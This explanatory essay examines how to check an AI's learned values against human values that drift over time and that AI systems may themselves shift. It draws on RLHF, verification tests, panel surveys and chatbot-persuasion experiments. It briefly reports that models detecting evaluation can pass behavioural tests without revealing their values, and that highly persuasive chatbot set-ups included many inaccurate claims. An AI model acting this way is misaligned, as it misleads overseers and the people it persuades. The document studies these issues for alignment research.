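# Checking an AI's Learned Values When Human Values Change and AI Can Change Them

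## What does it mean to check an AI's learned values against human values?

AI developers usually have a system infer what people value from their choices, their ratings of its outputs, or text they have written, rather than giving it a written list. Everything the system has inferred about what people value is its *learned value model*, whether this sits in a separate component or is only implicit in the system's behaviour. A *value check* tests whether the learned value model matches human values closely enough for people to trust it. The test compares the model with a set of human values, called the *reference values*. People's values change over time, so the reference values depend on when the tester compiles them. The AI being tested may also have contributed to those changes.

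### How a system learns what people value

Most methods aim at a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone wants more. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. An algorithm takes a record of, say, someone's driving and searches for the reward function under which that driving would make sense. People slip, so the usual assumption is that they pick better options more often, though not always. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

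P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is how much the person values its outcome on average. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best option. From the observed choices, the algorithm infers a U that would have made them likely.

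Chatbots learn largely from comparisons, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so comparisons determine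 only the differences between scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and training on tasks whose results a computer can verify.

Text can shape an AI's learned values in two ways. In Constitutional AI, one of the methods reviewed in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), developers write down principles and use them to generate the training feedback. Text also has a less deliberate influence, because a reward model normally starts as a general language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and some effects of that training remain. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models. When the question was what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants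 of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. One-word answers are a crude test, and the overall difference between the two families was medium-sized, but it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

The people who supplied the comparisons didn't ask for that difference, which is one good reason to test a learned value model before relying on it. Another is that training magnifies the value model's mistakes. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a reward function by comparing the outputs of an ordinary language model with those of a version trained to be less toxic. When they trained a model on their first, loose estimate, it avoided toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly.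 Using estimates from further rounds of data fixed these problems. The loose estimate had fitted the evidence, as many wrong reward functions do. Even a function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour.

### A driver's test for robots

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest formal version of a value check. The goal was a "driver's test", a handful of questions that a person could put to any robot, however it had learned, to find out whether its values were acceptable. This is more modest than reconstructing the robot's whole reward function, since a robot can fail the test without the tester knowing everything it values.

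Their definition needs three ingredients. The human has a reward function R. The robot has a policy π, meaning a complete account of what it would do in every situation, or state, s. And V_R(π, s) is the total reward, by the human's own R, that the robot can expect to collect if it starts in s, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Writing "best" for the policy that collects the most, the robot's policy is *ε-value-aligned* when

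V_R(best, s) − V_R(π, s) ≤ ε, for every state s.

A robot is aligned to within ε if, wherever it starts, its behavior gives the human at most ε less value than the best possible behavior would. Exact alignment means ε = 0. Because the definition is based on how much the robot's behavior is worth to the human, their reward functions need not be identical. For example, a robot whose reward function is exactly double the human's would still count as aligned.

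A test can pass a robot it should fail or fail one it should pass, and Brown and colleagues limit the probability of each error. The probability of passing a robot that falls short by more than ε can be at most δ_fpr (the allowed false-pass rate), and the probability of failing a robot within ε can be at most δ_fnr (the allowed false-fail rate). The task is to find the smallest set of questions that stays within both limits.

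Their main theorem is that a short test can verify exact alignment under two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning it always takes the best action by its own reward function. It must also share the human's reward features, meaning both score a state as a weighted sum of the same qualities and can differ only in the weights. If one action in a state is best for the human and another is worse, that comparison gives an inequality that the human's weights satisfy. If the robot's weights satisfy all the same inequalities, every action the robot might take is also best by the human's reward function. Most of the inequalities are redundant, so the examiner needs to test only the rest. The examiner can ask for the robot's weights or for its scores in particular states. Asking for scores never requires more questions than there are features. The examiner can also ask which of two courses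 of action the robot prefers.

In one example, a robot moves across a small island laid out as a grid. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to check the robot's values. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. In a driving simulator, with a program standing in for the human, one six-question test separated good robots from bad with perfect accuracy. In a first pilot using real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

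That drop shows how much depends on the assumptions, and so does another of the paper's results. If the examiner can only watch what a robot does, with no guarantee that it is rational, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that moves at random among four directions, only one of which is correct, has a (1/4)^n chance of answering n questions correctly. That chance shrinks fast but never reaches zero. Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption, and defend it by arguing that the features can be arbitrarily complex and can include ones that a neural network has learned.

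This is the problem as it stood in 2021, framed for robots and grids. Later work has mostly added ways to measure uncertainty. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) had a robot track every reward function its teacher might plausibly have. The robot stopped asking for demonstrations only once it was confident that its behavior would fall only slightly short of what the teacher wanted. On a small grid, five or six demonstrations were enough. Bou and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. Their method infers a range of possible objectives and flags the prompts where the inference shouldn't be trusted.

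Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that when a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, passing a finite test of behaviour does not establish which values the model has. A review of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), concludes that alignment needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life. That is sensible, but each round of monitoring needs its own standard for correct answers.

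### The missing date

For Brown and colleagues, the human's reward function "provides the ground truth", and it is not tied to any particular time. The later tests also use a fixed standard. The teacher in Trinh and colleagues' experiments has one true reward function throughout, and Bou and colleagues use a fixed toxicity classifier in place of human judges. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques also model human preferences with a single, static reward function.

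Leaving the reference values R undated often does no harm, because people are unlikely to change their minds about some of the things tested, such as whether a robot should walk into the sea. The date matters when a system stays in use for years, or when the test covers things on which people change their minds. R should then be the values of a *time slice*, meaning the values that a person or population holds at one moment. The definition of alignment gives a separate result for each slice. *Drift* is the change from one slice to another, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement.

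An AI can pass a test of its values today and fail the same test later because the person's values have changed. Suppose a person cares about two things, health and pleasure, and weights them 0.7 and 0.3 today but 0.4 and 0.6 in five years. An AI has learned weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The test is a forced choice between one unit of health and one unit of pleasure. Today the person and the AI both choose health, so the AI passes. In five years the person chooses pleasure, but the AI, whose weights haven't changed, still chooses health and fails. By the person's new weights, the AI's choice is worth 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the value of choosing pleasure.

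Drift can also run in the AI's favour. Suppose the examiner offers one unit of health against two of pleasure:

| Choice on offer | Person today | AI, then and now | Person in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 health or 1 pleasure | health (0.7 v 0.3) | health (0.6 v 0.4) | pleasure (0.4 v 0.6) |
| 1 health or 2 pleasure | health (0.7 v 0.6) | pleasure (0.6 v 0.8) | pleasure (0.4 v 1.2) |

On this second question, the AI fails today and passes in five years, again without having changed. The ceilings on false passes and false fails don't prevent this, because they limit errors about the R that the examiner used, not how far that R will be from the person's values later.

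Now suppose the AI is the assistant that planned the person's meals and weekends for those five years, and that without it the weight on health would have slipped only from 0.7 to 0.65. Of the total drift of 0.3, 0.05 would have happened anyway and the AI accounts for the other 0.25. That 0.25 is the AI's *influence*, the difference between how someone's values develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Großmann calls the general phenomenon "performative target shift", because the AI's actions move the target by which people later judge it. In real life nobody can observe the 0.65, because the person did not also live through those five years without the assistant.

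An AI can also influence a person by keeping their values from changing. An assistant might keep offering only what suits the person's current weights, until the person hardly considers anything else. At the scale of a society, this worry is called *lock-in*, a state in which some set of values has become dominant and very hard to revise. An AI that had frozen its user's values in this way would get the same marks every year, but so would an AI whose user had reconsidered their values each year and kept them. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the marks alone.

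That failed test raises three separate questions. The first is whether people's values shift enough during an AI system's working life to change the answers, which surveys and experiments can investigate. The second is whose values should count when a person today would disagree with the same person five years from now. Measurement cannot settle this, because both sets of weights may accurately reflect what the person cared about at the time. The third is whether the people who supply the answers can still be trusted as judges. Even if an examiner chooses the right date and records every answer accurately, the AI may have created the preferences it is being graded against.

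## How much do human values change, and how fast?

How much human values change depends on the timescale. Over days, people often change their answers to the same moral question, but most of those changes don't last. Over a few years, few adults change their attitudes permanently. Populations change more than individuals do, largely because younger people with different views replace older ones. Over centuries, a society can reverse its judgment on something as basic as whether slavery is acceptable.

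### From one session to the next

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They invited each person to five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 pairs of patients in each. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

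Every session repeated six of the pairs twice, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest pairs, while the features were split four to four in the two hardest. The researchers treated the patient someone chose most often as that person's usual answer, then counted departures from it. These made up about 6 to 20% of answers, depending on the pair, and were more common in hard cases. People who weighed many features at once were less consistent. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less consistent, so haste probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency.

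A person could waver on single cases while keeping the same overall priorities. To look for changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. The predictions tended to match less when the sessions were further apart, as one would expect if priorities were drifting. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the study lasted two weeks at most.

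Some people changed far more than others. Keswani and colleagues split the group at the median on both measures, which left 147 people whose answers and models were both steady, and 153 whose answers and models were both unsteady. The steady people came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. The unsteady people kept using many features and kept shifting the weights they gave them. The researchers report that this shifting accumulated strongly over the sessions, but their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can't fall, even for someone whose weights only vary around a fixed point.

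AI models trained on the answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. The gap was largest for small neural networks trained on one person at a time, and smallest for a language model trained on everyone's answers, which did worse for all groups. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session of an unsteady person's answers also got worse over the course of later questions. We can't tell from the choices alone whether someone who starts ignoring half the features is tired or has worked out what they really care about. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow only the second kind of change.

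In an earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, much the same team (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people about kidney allocation in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in clear-cut cases and 86 to 88% of the time in the contested cases of the larger experiment.

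Boerstler and colleagues also worked out how much disagreement the model-fitting creates by itself. They simulated participants who always applied a fixed rule, such as favouring whoever had waited longest and using the number of dependents to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real people. More than half of the apparent change in people's priorities would therefore have shown up even if everyone had answered consistently.

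Models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time, so people look barely more like their past selves than like strangers. But this comparison understates the difference, because the researchers fitted the models used to compare strangers to all of each person's sessions together, which leaves less room for fitting errors than a single session does.

Reflection probably doesn't explain most of these changed answers. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six acts of killing one person to save five, then to rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale between "should" and "should not". When most of the same people returned for a third round, those who had reversed a judgment had about five times the odds of reversing it again as those who hadn't. Under a fifth of the reversals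 came from people who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas. If most reversals had been reasoned, they should have lasted longer, and more people should have remembered making them.

### What inconsistency does to a value check

Suppose a person has a usual answer to every question and gives it 90% of the time, with the other 10% being random slips. This person's values never change. If an examiner asks each question twice, the two answers will conflict whenever exactly one of them is a slip:

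0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The person contradicts themselves on 18% of the questions. An AI that had learned the person's usual answers perfectly would match only 90% of the answers given in any one sitting. Suppose the examiner required a perfect score on a six-question test, like one that Brown and colleagues tried in their driving simulator. The AI would fail 47% of the time, because the chance of matching all six answers is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

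The examiner can reduce the effect of slips by asking each question several times and keeping the majority answer. That answer will be the person's usual one 97% of the time if the question is asked three times, and 99% if it is asked five times. This works only if the slips are independent and the repeats are close together. If the repeats were spread over several years, the majority vote would mix the person's old values with their new ones.

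Slips also hide real changes. Suppose 5% of people truly switch their usual answer to a question between two survey dates. The share of people who contradict themselves then rises from 18% to about 21%. In a sample of 400, chance alone typically moves that share by about two points, so the examiner could easily miss the change.

A third round of questions makes the change easier to find. Take someone who says yes with a fixed probability p, whatever they said before. The chance that they change their answer in the second round and then stick to the new one (yes, no, no or no, yes, yes) is

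p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p).

If people's answers are only fluctuating, half of those who change their answer between the first and second rounds will keep the new answer in the third, and half will go back (yes, no, yes or no, yes, no). If clearly more than half keep it, some of them have changed their minds for good.

### Over an adult life

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this reasoning to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, which has tracked the views and habits of American adults since 1972. Between 2006 and 2014 its interviewers questioned some of the same people three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

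E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the predictive weight given to the second answer. If people fluctuate around settled tendencies, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better and φ moves towards 1. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for about 40% of them there was no sign of lasting change.

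Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 were only fluctuating, about 129 of them would be expected to give the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because the expected figure of 129 assumes that nobody had changed for good. The total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance. Those 37 would still be only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% for most questions and never above 5%, so even if their figures were doubled, lasting change would still be rare.

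Vaisey and Kiley got a similar result with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analysed each group of interviewees separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled tendencies explained 71% of these sets better, lasting change explained 16% better, and the rest were unclear. Only reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting change in every group, and these are behaviours more than values. People with settled tendencies can still give quite different answers from one interview to the next.

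These interviews predate chatbots, so they give a rough idea of how little adults' attitudes moved before people could discuss them with an AI, but they don't show how much AI systems move those attitudes. In the 2020 method, however, the constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction, so the method would miss a whole population becoming steadily more tolerant if everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Four years is also a short time. If 1.6% of people changed their minds for good every two years, about 15% would have done so after twenty years.

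How much people's values change also depends on their age. On some questions, including political outlook and whether people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change among people up to 30 and none among older ones. Rosenfeld likewise argues in *Moving a Mountain* that most core attitudes are stable partly because they tend to crystallise as people become adults. Others think short panels have exaggerated this stability. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports growing evidence from longer-running panels that attitudes and values change after major transitions in adult life. It proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still adapt.

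Slow change can also build up across a whole adulthood. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* analysed American survey data from 1974 to 2018 and found that, in every generation studied, people on average described their politics as more conservative as they aged. A four-year panel would probably miss this change. It isn't certain that people's values changed, because "liberal" and "conservative" didn't mean the same things in 2018 as in 1974.

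An examiner can't rely on people to predict how much their values will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the "end of history illusion". People of all ages predicted less change in their values, personalities and tastes over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. But the memories may be wrong rather than the predictions, since people can exaggerate how different they used to be. The General Social Survey panels avoid this problem because they recorded people's answers at the time. They suggest that a forecast of "about the same" would have been right for most specific attitudes over a few years.

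### From one generation to the next

A population's values can change even if no individual's values do. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of those born before 1928 but only 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 about a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, although opinion within each of those birth cohorts (people born in the same period) had barely changed. The overall share fell because the older cohorts had died off.

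Sociologists distinguish *cohort replacement*, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, from *intracohort change*, in which members of the same generation change their minds. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) explains that replacement is gradual, while intracohort change can transform opinion within a short period and among people of all ages.

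In the United States, attitudes have usually changed more through younger cohorts replacing older ones than through change within cohorts. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) compared 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. For 195 of them, or 69%, the differences between cohorts were larger than the changes within cohorts. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and within three decades so few did that the survey dropped the question. *How common is opinion change* (Vaisey, 2023) attributes about 85% of the change in opinion on interracial marriage to cohort replacement.

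Attitudes to same-sex relationships are the main exception. From 1973 to 1991, between 70 and 78% of Americans in the survey said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, according to Keleher and Smith, and by 2004 the figure was 57%. Downey's *Sexual morality* also counts people who answered "almost always wrong", and reports that the combined share fell by almost 50 percentage points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen slightly since 2020. Many people changed their minds. The Economist's *Talkin' 'bout my generation* reports that support for gay marriage among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 20% in 2004 to 49% about fifteen years later, and that it rose by roughly as much in the other generations.

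Researchers disagree about how much of this shift came from people changing their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite several earlier studies in which change within cohorts mattered much more than the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones. Downey's estimates attribute more to differences between cohorts, though they also show unusually strong change within cohorts over time. The effects are hard to separate partly because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. The data therefore contain only two independent quantities from which to estimate the effects of growing older, living through a particular period and belonging to a particular generation. Any split among these three effects, including Vaisey's 85%, depends on assumptions.

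Opinion on extramarital sex, by contrast, has hardly changed. Nearly all Americans said it was wrong in the early 1970s, and nearly all still do. Disapproval of same-sex relations fell sharply over the same half century, even though the survey asks about both in almost the same words and offers the same four answers. The most bitterly contested issues do not necessarily change the fastest. When Hout ranked his 283 variables by how much they had changed, approval of gay marriage came 5th and abortion 237th.

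History suggests that an examiner would struggle to sort the questions in a value check into stable ones, which need no date, and shifting ones, which do. In 1990, opposition to same-sex relations had been high and nearly flat for as long as the survey had existed, so an examiner would have classed the question as stable. Opposition later fell. All of this evidence comes from one country, and other societies may have changed at different speeds or in different directions.

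### Slavery, over centuries

For most of recorded history, slavery had respectable defenders. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature and that being ruled was good for them. In the American South, ministers defended slavery from the Bible, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". These men thought slavery was right, or at least that they could justify it to other educated people.

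Organised opposition to slavery grew quickly in the late 18th century. Campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade in 1787, and hundreds of petitions to Parliament followed. In the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791 and won their freedom and an independent state. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil did so in 1888. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 but restored it in 1802, and didn't abolish it for good until 1848.

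We can't tell from the laws abolishing slavery exactly when most people's values changed. In the United States, an army imposed abolition on millions of people who still believed in slavery. The British act compensated slave owners but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Nobody polled the public in 1800, least of all enslaved people, who didn't need a change in values to oppose their own enslavement.

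Text offers a substitute of sorts. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Their embeddings came from English books, with a separate set for each decade from 1800 to 1999. They took lists of virtue and vice words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists, averaged the positions of the words in each list, and measured whether a word such as "slavery" was closer to the virtue average or the vice average. The closer the word was to one average, the higher the probability that their model gave to that class.

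In the early 19th century, the word "slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice. Over the next 200 years it moved to the centre of vice, with a marked drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved in the opposite direction, from subversion towards fairness. Both shifts fit the known history well enough to suggest that the method detects real changes.

It is less clear what the changes in these scores reflect. The method classifies virtue and vice words from the 1990s correctly about 90% of the time, but its scores correlate only moderately (0.43) with people's ratings of how pleasant words are, and those ratings are modern too. The dictionary of virtues and vices dates from 2009, so the method scores the language of 1800 against a modern list. The scores also mix changes in opinion with changes in what words mean, as with "gay". When Xie and colleagues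 searched 10,000 common nouns for the ones that had moved fastest towards vice, the top ten included "cheerfulness" and "seriousness", but it seems unlikely that English speakers turned against both.

Embeddings also reflect how authors used a word, and authors were a small and mostly privileged part of the population. Books attacking slavery and books defending it both put the word "slavery" among moral terms, so its average position depends partly on who was publishing. Embeddings can be used to roughly date a change in how English books treated slavery, but not to estimate the share of people who thought slavery was wrong in 1830, which is necessary for setting reference values for that year. Measurements of this kind also can't show whether the change was progress.

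### Are basic values stable underneath?

One could accept all of this and still deny that values change. On this view, people in every age care about much the same things, such as safety, fairness and the welfare of those close to them, but their beliefs about the world and the way they apply their values change. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up the best-known list of basic values, which has ten entries, including security, benevolence and tradition. If so, a value check limited to basic values could ignore the date.

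Some of the evidence is consistent with the view that people's basic values change less than their moral judgments do. Aristotle's claim that certain people are incapable of governing themselves is partly a factual claim, and a false one, so someone could reject his defense of slavery without adopting a new value. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how the American debate about same-sex couples moved from religion and morality to civil rights. They cite experiments in which people became more accepting after hearing arguments that gay rights were not inherently a religious question. Those people may have applied a belief in equality that they already held. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm are more stable than objections based on social norms or religion, which would explain why disapproval of adultery has lasted.

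Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue the opposite. If stable values anchored people's judgments, people should at least judge the same act the same way a week later, and often they don't. But this inconsistency is weaker evidence against stable values than it looks, because someone who gives two considerations nearly equal weight will waver between them even if the weights never change. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities.

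The better reply is that a list of values leaves out most of what matters. People who all value both tradition and equality can disagree about nearly everything, depending on which they put first. In the earlier example, the person valued health and pleasure throughout, and a change in how much weight they gave each was enough to turn a pass into a fail. It is also not obvious that deciding who deserves fair treatment is just a matter of applying fairness. Most people today consider it one of the most important values a person can have, and it is where they disagree with Calhoun.

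Testing only basic values would make the check more stable over time, but only by making it easier to pass. John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, would have agreed that fairness is good and cruelty is bad, and so would an AI that had learned its values from him. To tell that AI from one that people today could trust, an examiner would have to ask about slavery itself, and the answer scored as correct would depend on the date of the reference values.

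## Do AI systems shift what people value?

In several large experiments, talking with a chatbot for a few minutes changed what people thought about a political issue, and part of the change was still there a month later. There is much less evidence about whether AI systems change people's values, because almost none of the experiments measured values.

### Beliefs, opinions and values

An AI system can change someone's factual beliefs, such as how much a policy would reduce pollution; their opinions, such as whether the government should adopt the policy; and their values, such as how much they care about clean air compared with other things. Opinions depend on both beliefs and values, so a change of opinion doesn't show which of the two has changed.

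Suppose a city is considering a ban on cars in its centre. One resident gives clean air a weight of 0.4 and convenience a weight of 0.6, and expects the ban to bring two units of clean air and cost two units of convenience. By those weights the ban is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the resident opposes it. A chatbot could reverse this opinion with evidence that the ban would bring four units of clean air:

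0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4

It could also leave the resident's beliefs alone and persuade them to swap the two weights:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

A survey that asked only about the ban would record the same change in both cases. An examiner could tell them apart by fixing the facts in the question, for example by asking whether the resident would give up one unit of convenience for one unit of clean air. A resident who had only learned something about pollution would still say no. A value check built from such questions could remain reliable despite a good deal of AI influence on people's beliefs, but not if AI influenced the weight they give to each value.

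### Experiments on beliefs and opinions

Early experiments tested writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

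*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether talking with an AI changes factual beliefs. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

More recent work on writing assistants comes closer to moral questions. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people and found that participants' attitudes moved towards the position built into the assistant's suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These changes of opinion may not reflect changes in values, because someone can turn against the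 death penalty either because they have come to care more about mercy or because they no longer think it deters murder.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The combined sample was 76,977 people. They rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. In the first experiment, GPT-4o moved it by about 10 points, and 36 to 42% of that effect remained a month later.

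Choices between candidates moved less, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of two candidates. The American experiment had 2,306 participants (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, people were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the rival. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the American shifts were larger than the average effect of political advertising,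 and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so people might react differently outside an experiment.

It is less clear that AI systems persuade better than people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. The researchers first reported that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, but withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. On the topics where opinions were strongest, even GPT-4 with personal facts had no clear advantage over people. The study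 measured opinions only right after the debate.

AI may not need conversation to persuade people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages alone changed attitudes among 4,829 people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although tailoring again added little, about 0.4 points.

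Most of this opinion change probably came from changes in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, and the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, worked worse than the simple instruction. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian study, chatbots raised people's intention to vote for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when told to avoid facts and evidence. The same instruction made no clear difference for his rival, Mark Carney. This evidence is indirect, because a new fact can also draw attention to something a person had been neglecting, and nobody asked participants questions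 with the facts held fixed.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the *Science* version of Hackenburg and colleagues' work, reports that the most persuasive set-up moved opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of the factual claims in that set-up were inaccurate. An examiner who asked those participants about policies would record some false beliefs along with their values.

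### An experiment on moral judgments

The experiment that comes closest to testing values is small. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts a third time.

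When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition didn't change significantly. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the changes during that period were not statistically significant.

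Ordinary variation in people's moral ratings could also explain part of this result, because an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose someone's rating of an act is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7 on any occasion. The chatbot argues for leniency if they say 7 and for strictness if they say 3, but in both cases their next rating would average 5 even if they ignored it. In this design, the chatbot always pushes in the direction that the ratings would tend to move anyway.

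The average for the control acts can't rule out regression to the mean, because it combines high ratings that would tend to fall with low ones that would tend to rise. A better comparison would use only control acts whose initial ratings were equally high or low. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. It is also less likely to explain the immediate changes than the changes two weeks later, because people could remember the rating they had given minutes earlier.

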